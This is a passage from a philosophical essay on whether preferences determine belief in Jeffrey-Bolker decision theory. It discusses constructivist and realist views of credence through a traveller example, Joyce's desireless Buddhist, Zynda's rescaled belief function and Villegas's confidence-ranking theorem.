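Jeffrey comes close to stating this argument in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. He describes a thesis he calls the primacy of practical reason, according to which people with identical preference rankings are in the same belief state. In his own theory, it follows that a belief state is usually an infinite set of probability functions. The traveller's credence in reaching the city would then be the whole interval from 0 to 0.5, and no number within it would be the right one. But Jeffrey does not insist on the thesis. He claims only that it makes sense and fits Ramsey's remark that the theory measures belief as a basis of action.

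The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* reports that Jeffrey counted the lack of uniqueness as an advantage and considered the unique answers of other theories spurious, because most beliefs and desires are imprecise. This is compatible with what he wrote, but imprecision doesn't require the primacy of practical reason. In an example Jeffrey takes from de Finetti, someone may give A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 without having any definite probability for "A and B". The laws of probability require only that it be between 0.1 and 0.3, and this range doesn't depend on her preferences.

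Jeffrey also denied that real people have complete rankings. His example is a person who ranks only five propositions. From best to worst, they are C, D, T, not C and not D. Even this fragment reveals something about her beliefs. With T at 0, Q(C) and Q(not C) must add up to 0, so

P(C)/P(not C) = −V(not C)/V(C).

C is better than D, and "not C" is less bad than "not D", so the odds of C must be lower than the odds of D. The traveller ranks the city above the village but missing the city below missing the village, so this ranking doesn't determine which place is likelier.

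Someone may have several such fragments with only T in common. Jeffrey represents her beliefs by all the probabilities that fit the fragments, so her belief state is a set partly because her preferences have gaps. He also conceded to the statistician I. J. Good that these sets are rough descriptions with artificially sharp boundaries. These views make him sympathetic to the argument's conclusion but don't commit him to its first premise.

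### Starting from preference

Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026) defines *constructivism* as the view that preferences are fundamental and probabilities are a way of describing patterns in them. Elliott quotes Patrick Maher's constructivist statement that talk of probability and utility is "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". Realists hold instead that credences exist in their own right and help cause preferences.

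Vladimir Nesov reached a similar view from the mathematics. In his drawing of propositions as vectors, nothing marks P as the measure of belief, because P and Q can exchange roles. Suppose we move the traveller's zero so that T is worth 2. The city is then worth 3, the village 2.5, the swamp 1.5 and the badlands 1. Multiplying each by its probability of 0.25, and dividing by 2 so that the total is 1, gives

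0.375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125.

These are her probabilities at c = 0.5. So the number that one representation gives as the probability of the city is, in another, the city's share of total value. This works for every positive c, because

P(1 + cV) = c × P × (V + 1/c).

The right-hand side is probability times desirability, with the zero of desirability moved to 1/c below T and the total scaled to 1.

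We can't tell the two measures apart by how learning changes them either. When the traveller becomes certain of E, we restrict both P and Q to the possibilities in E and rescale them. Nesov therefore regards a prior as part of an agent's preferences, no more objective than her utilities. He has since limited this claim to cases where someone's way of making decisions is already given. He considers probability much more of a separate thing for someone who has only a world and a vague idea of how to act in it.

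The exchange of roles shows that a ranking doesn't determine which of its two measures is probability and which is value, but it leaves open whether something else does. Suppose the traveller knows that one in four people at this fork ends up in the city. That is a good reason to set her probability for the city at 0.25, but no reason to set the city's share of total value at 0.25. Knowledge of frequencies therefore bears on only one of the measures, although we can't tell which one from her ranking.

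### Probability as caring

A more radical proposal makes probability itself a kind of value. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai asks what probabilities mean when we assign them to entire possible histories of the world, and considers four answers:

- Only one history is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.
- All of them are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one we are in.
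- Some are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
- All of them are real, and probabilities measure how much we care about each.

Dai's main difficulty is that every answer involves an arbitrary choice. A probability we hold before observing anything should express total ignorance, but any particular choice contains some information. We might favour histories that a short computer program could generate, for example, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. Dai leans towards the last answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but that answer adds another hard problem to those we already have about values.

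A reader objected that we could then choose to care only about histories in which everything goes well for us. Dai replied that people don't care this way. If you became convinced that all possible histories are real and still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, you already care more about some histories than others, and not just about the ones where you win.

This is a fair answer to the reader. But suppose someone spends her savings on lottery tickets because she cares only about the histories in which she wins. According to Dai's proposal, she has unusual values but has made no mistake. Most of us would say that she is wrong about her chances, and the proposal gives us no way to say so.

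The proposal makes the transformation less mysterious. If P is how much the traveller cares about a possibility, and V is how good she finds it, then moving from c = 0 to c = 0.5 only transfers some of her concern from one column to the other. We wouldn't expect a sharp boundary between two kinds of caring. In the essay that features the traveller, Abram Demski suggested that the transformation makes it more natural to see probability as a measure of caring, and that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation.

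Demski later gave a more modest account of what the essay showed. He wrote that much of its point was that an agent can have an expected value for everything without having a utility function. A utility function assigns values to complete descriptions of a world, which people find nearly impossible to compare. Comparing two events is much easier, and Jeffrey and Bolker's theory requires only that. This claim about value doesn't require us to give up facts about credence, since someone can have no utility function over complete worlds and still have a definite opinion about whether it will rain.

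### Bets on distant planets

Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) also puts choice before probability, but doesn't treat all probabilities as arbitrary. If a friend says there's a 50% chance Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi wants to be able to say the friend is wrong. He tries to define probability by the bets a person would accept, but keeps finding that the answer depends on what the person values. For example, ten dollars with hyperinflation may be worth less than one dollar without it, so he uses chocolate instead of money as the stake.

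Bets with chocolate as the prize fail to measure credence in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she can choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability for heads is supposed to be the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two options.

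If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the first option is worth 1/2 and the second is worth ½p + ½(2p), so p is 1/3. But she may think that having exactly the same experience twice is no better than having it once. Then only the chance of at least one chocolate matters, and she is indifferent when

½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = ½,

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her probability for heads has changed because of her opinion about the value of repeated experiences.

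Matolcsi's best prize is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. To find your probability for hyperinflation, you compare a planet that appears if there is hyperinflation with one that appears if a random number is below p. He considers this good enough for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain. But even this prize doesn't work for questions such as whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. For those questions, he gives up on probabilities and asks which action would lead to a better world.

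A reader replied that these difficulties count against particular definitions rather than probability itself, because how likely something is differs from how one would bet on it. That seems right, but for the argument against separation, the distant planet is more interesting in the cases where it works. It is a prize that is equally good in every state, like the outcomes of Savage's constant acts, so preferences about such planets would give the traveller a single value of c. Matolcsi starts from choices and still gets definite probabilities for ordinary events, because he lets people rank gambles that nobody could offer them.

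### The Buddhist without desires

If preferences settled belief, a person's opinions would depend on how strongly she felt about things. Joyce finds this unacceptable and, relying on Jeffrey's report, credits the point to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The traveller's case shows how odd this would be. At present her ranking fits any probability for the city between 0 and 0.5. Suppose she comes to dread some very unlikely fate in the badlands, with desirability −10, and to long for an equally unlikely meeting in the city, with desirability 10. Suppose also that the desirabilities of the other possibilities in each place change just enough to keep the city's overall desirability at 1 and the badlands' at −1.

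Now c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of the city between 0.225 and 0.275. If there were no facts about her credences beyond what her ranking settles, she would have formed a fairly precise opinion about the city merely by acquiring a new fear and a new hope, without learning anything about the roads.

Joyce gives the extreme case of a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. She is indifferent between all propositions, so every desirability is 0, and any probability function that gives each proposition except F a positive probability fits her ranking. Her preferences therefore reveal no opinions beyond those that logic requires. Yet she can think that rain is unlikely, or that dark clouds are evidence of rain. Joyce regards the idea that preferences determine beliefs as a relic of behaviourism, which held that psychology should deal only with what we can observe.

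In *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), Elliott defends accounts of belief that centre on preference, and complains that critics too often dismiss them as behaviourist or anti-realist. He starts from Ramsey's view that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". This suggests what is probably the constructivist's best reply to Joyce, which is that someone can be prepared to act without having any occasion to. On this view, the Buddhist's opinion about rain consists in what she *would* prefer if she wanted something, such as to stay dry.

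The reply is plausible, but it undermines the second premise. Once we count the preferences an agent would have with other desires, they settle more than her actual ranking does. Suppose the traveller stopped caring about where she ended up and cared only about which path she took, with the left path worth 1 and the right path worth −1. The city is on the left and the badlands are on the right. If her beliefs are those at c = 0, the city world is now worth 0 to her, and so is T. If they are those at c = 0.5, the city world is worth

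(0.375 − 0.125)/0.5 = 0.5,

while T is worth 0.5625 − 0.4375 = 0.125. So in the second case she would be pleased to learn that she was in the city world, and in the first she wouldn't care. Her actual preferences are the same in both cases, but the preferences she would have with different desires are not.

A constructivist could object that this example assumes her beliefs would stay the same while her desires changed. The reply about the Buddhist makes the same assumption. If wanting to stay dry might also change the Buddhist's opinion about rain, we can't infer what she believes now from what she would prefer then. And assuming that her desires could change while her beliefs stayed the same already treats credence and value as separate things. The constructivist can avoid this assumption by counting only actual preferences, but that implies that the Buddhist has no opinion about rain.

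### Whether more preferences would settle more

The second premise is a theorem about bounded rankings of news, but the argument requires it to be true of everything an agent prefers, which is much less certain. As we saw, either the traveller's view of a single gamble on a coin or Bradley's conditional prospects could determine c.

Joyce finds the prospects in such theories implausible, and he also has a reason to keep Jeffrey's theory even if the others succeeded. Jeffrey's formula gives the same desirability however we divide up the possibilities. We can calculate the value of the left path from the city and the swamp, or first divide each of them by the weather, and get the same answer. Savage's formula is sure to work only if we describe outcomes fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about, and people seldom face decisions in that form.

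Joyce therefore accepts that a ranking of news leaves c open and rejects the claim that preferences settle belief. In his view, non-uniqueness arises because we expect a theory of preference to do what also requires a theory of belief. This diagnosis seems better than the alternative, which relies on preferences about gambles that nobody could offer, even though a single opinion about likelihood would be enough.

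### Zynda's rescaled beliefs

Even if preferences don't settle everything about belief, we can still ask which features of a probability function correspond to anything in the agent. Nobody thinks that a person who is 69% confident has a little 0.69 somewhere in her head. Lyle Zynda raised the question in 2000 with an example that Elliott's 2026 paper develops. Take an agent who maximises expected utility in Savage's theory with probability p, and define a new belief function

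b = 9p + 1.

It runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. It isn't a probability, because when A and B exclude each other, b(A or B) is b(A) + b(B) − 1. But it can produce the same preferences if we change the rule for valuing gambles. For each outcome, we multiply its utility by b and then subtract the utility once. Consider a gamble with a 75% chance of a prize worth 1 and a 25% chance of a loss worth −1. Its expected utility is 0.5. The values of b are 7.75 and 3.25, so the new rule gives

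(7.75 − 1) + (−3.25 + 1) = 4.5,

which is nine times as much. Every other gamble's value is also multiplied by nine, so the ranking stays the same. Why, then, should we say that the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability?

Elliott quotes Alan Hájek's answer, which Hájek calls "flat-footed", that probability theory is defined by its usual axioms and b violates them. Elliott replies that credences are states of a person, not functions, and that the same state may have several correct numerical descriptions. For example, we normally add lengths when we put two rods end to end, but if we replaced every length m by 10ᵐ, we would multiply them instead. We would also have to rewrite the laws that involve length, such as Hooke's law, which states that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched. With the new numbers, the old equation would wrongly imply that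 an unstretched spring exerts a force, because 10⁰ is 1. The rewritten equation would describe the same springs as before.

Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realism by how much they allow a representation to change. *Numerical* realism allows only one correct belief function. *Scalar* realism also allows any positive multiple of it. *Structural* realism, which Elliott defends, allows any change of numbers as long as we rewrite the decision rule to match. The table shows which representations, on each view, describe the same beliefs and desires as p and the original utilities.

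| Representation | Numerical | Scalar | Structural | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| 9p + 1, with a new rule | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| 10ᵖ, with a new rule | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Distorted p, with an attitude to risk that cancels the distortion | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Other probabilities, with state-dependent utilities | Different | Different | Different | Same |

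The last row includes the householder by the river. A constructivist thinks the two descriptions of her mean the same thing because they fit the same bets, while a structural realist thinks they describe two people who would make the same bets for different reasons.

### Two descriptions in the same form

The traveller's representations are harder to dismiss than Zynda's. His b is not a probability and needs its own rule, so one can call it artificial or treat it as p in another notation. Neither response works for c = 0 and c = 0.5, because both give her probabilities that obey the usual laws and desirabilities that obey the usual averaging rule. Also, b rises with p and so ranks events in the same order, whereas the traveller's representations differ on whether the city is likelier than the swamp and whether her path is evidence of which world she is in.

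Zynda suggested that, if p and b describe the same beliefs, then at most the features they share are real. Applied consistently, this seems to leave only the order of likelihood. Elliott objects that we shouldn't compare descriptions written in different forms. Adding lengths in metres is meaningful, for example, even though lengths can also be put on a scale where they combine by multiplication. This objection doesn't help with the traveller, because the descriptions of her have the same form. If they describe the same state of mind, then only what they share is meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and they don't even share an order of likelihood.

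To assess whether two representations describe the same state of mind, we can use Elliott's test for structural sameness, which has two main parts. First, the theory must treat credence and utility as independent, so that any permitted belief function can go with any permitted utility function. Second, each number in the new representation must depend only on the corresponding number in the old one, as 9p + 1 depends only on p.

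Applying the first part to Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is awkward, because a full set of desirabilities already contains the probabilities. If A and B exclude each other and differ in desirability, the averaging rule gives

P(A)/P(B) = [V(A or B) − V(B)] / [V(A) − V(A or B)].

The city and the swamp together make up the left path, so the desirabilities of all three determine the ratio of the city's probability to the swamp's. This ratio is (0.25 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.25) = 1 at c = 0 and (0.222 + 0.667)/(0.667 − 0.222) = 2 at c = 0.5. We therefore can't change the traveller's probabilities while keeping all of her desirabilities the same.

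We can avoid this problem by starting with only the four destinations, since no further detail matters to her. Any four positive probabilities that add up to 1 can be combined with any four desirabilities, and averaging determines the rest. The transformation then fails the second part of the test. The city and the swamp both have a probability of 0.25 at c = 0, but at c = 0.5 their probabilities are 0.375 and 0.1875. The new probability therefore depends on the old desirability as well as the old probability, so a structural realist should conclude that the two representations describe different minds with the same preferences.

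A constructivist needn't accept this result, because the test treats credence and utility as independent causes of preference, and the constructivist denies that they are causes at all. Elliott's account covers what realists should say about the traveller. To show that realists are right, we need a reason, independent of preferences, to believe in credences.

### Belief before preference

One such reason is that people can compare likelihoods directly. Joyce cites a 1964 theorem by C. Villegas that doesn't involve preferences. It starts with a ranking of propositions by confidence, which must satisfy de Finetti's axioms. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must put T above F. If Z excludes both X and Y, then "X or Z" must rank at least as high as "Y or Z" exactly when X ranks at least as high as Y. Villegas added a continuity condition and required that every proposition above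 F split into less likely ones. Exactly one probability function then fits the ranking.

The Buddhist could have such a ranking. She might think rain tomorrow less likely than three heads in a row and more likely than four, which puts her probability for rain between 1/16 and 1/8. Finer comparisons would narrow that range, much as Savage's bets on eggs do, but without requiring her to want anything.

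In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024), Elliott calls this the epistemic approach to measuring belief, because it relies on how beliefs fit together. He generally prefers the decision-theoretic approach, which relies on how beliefs combine with desires to produce preferences. Bayesian theories often assume meaningful differences between belief functions that put propositions in the same order, and he thinks the usual epistemic approaches can't easily explain those differences. For example, Zynda's function, 9p + 1, fits a confidence ranking as well as p does, and Villegas's result gives a unique function only among those that obey the laws of probability. But Elliott also thinks it implausible that one approach is right for every purpose.

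The traveller's representations differ in the *order* of likelihood, so an order is enough to choose between them, whichever approach is better for measuring ratios. Suppose she is more confident of reaching the city than of getting heads twice in a row. Then c must be positive, since two heads have probability 0.25 in every representation. A realist can therefore resist the argument against separation without showing that exact numbers are psychologically real. It is enough that some comparisons of this kind are facts about what the traveller believes, even though nothing in her ranking of news depends on them.
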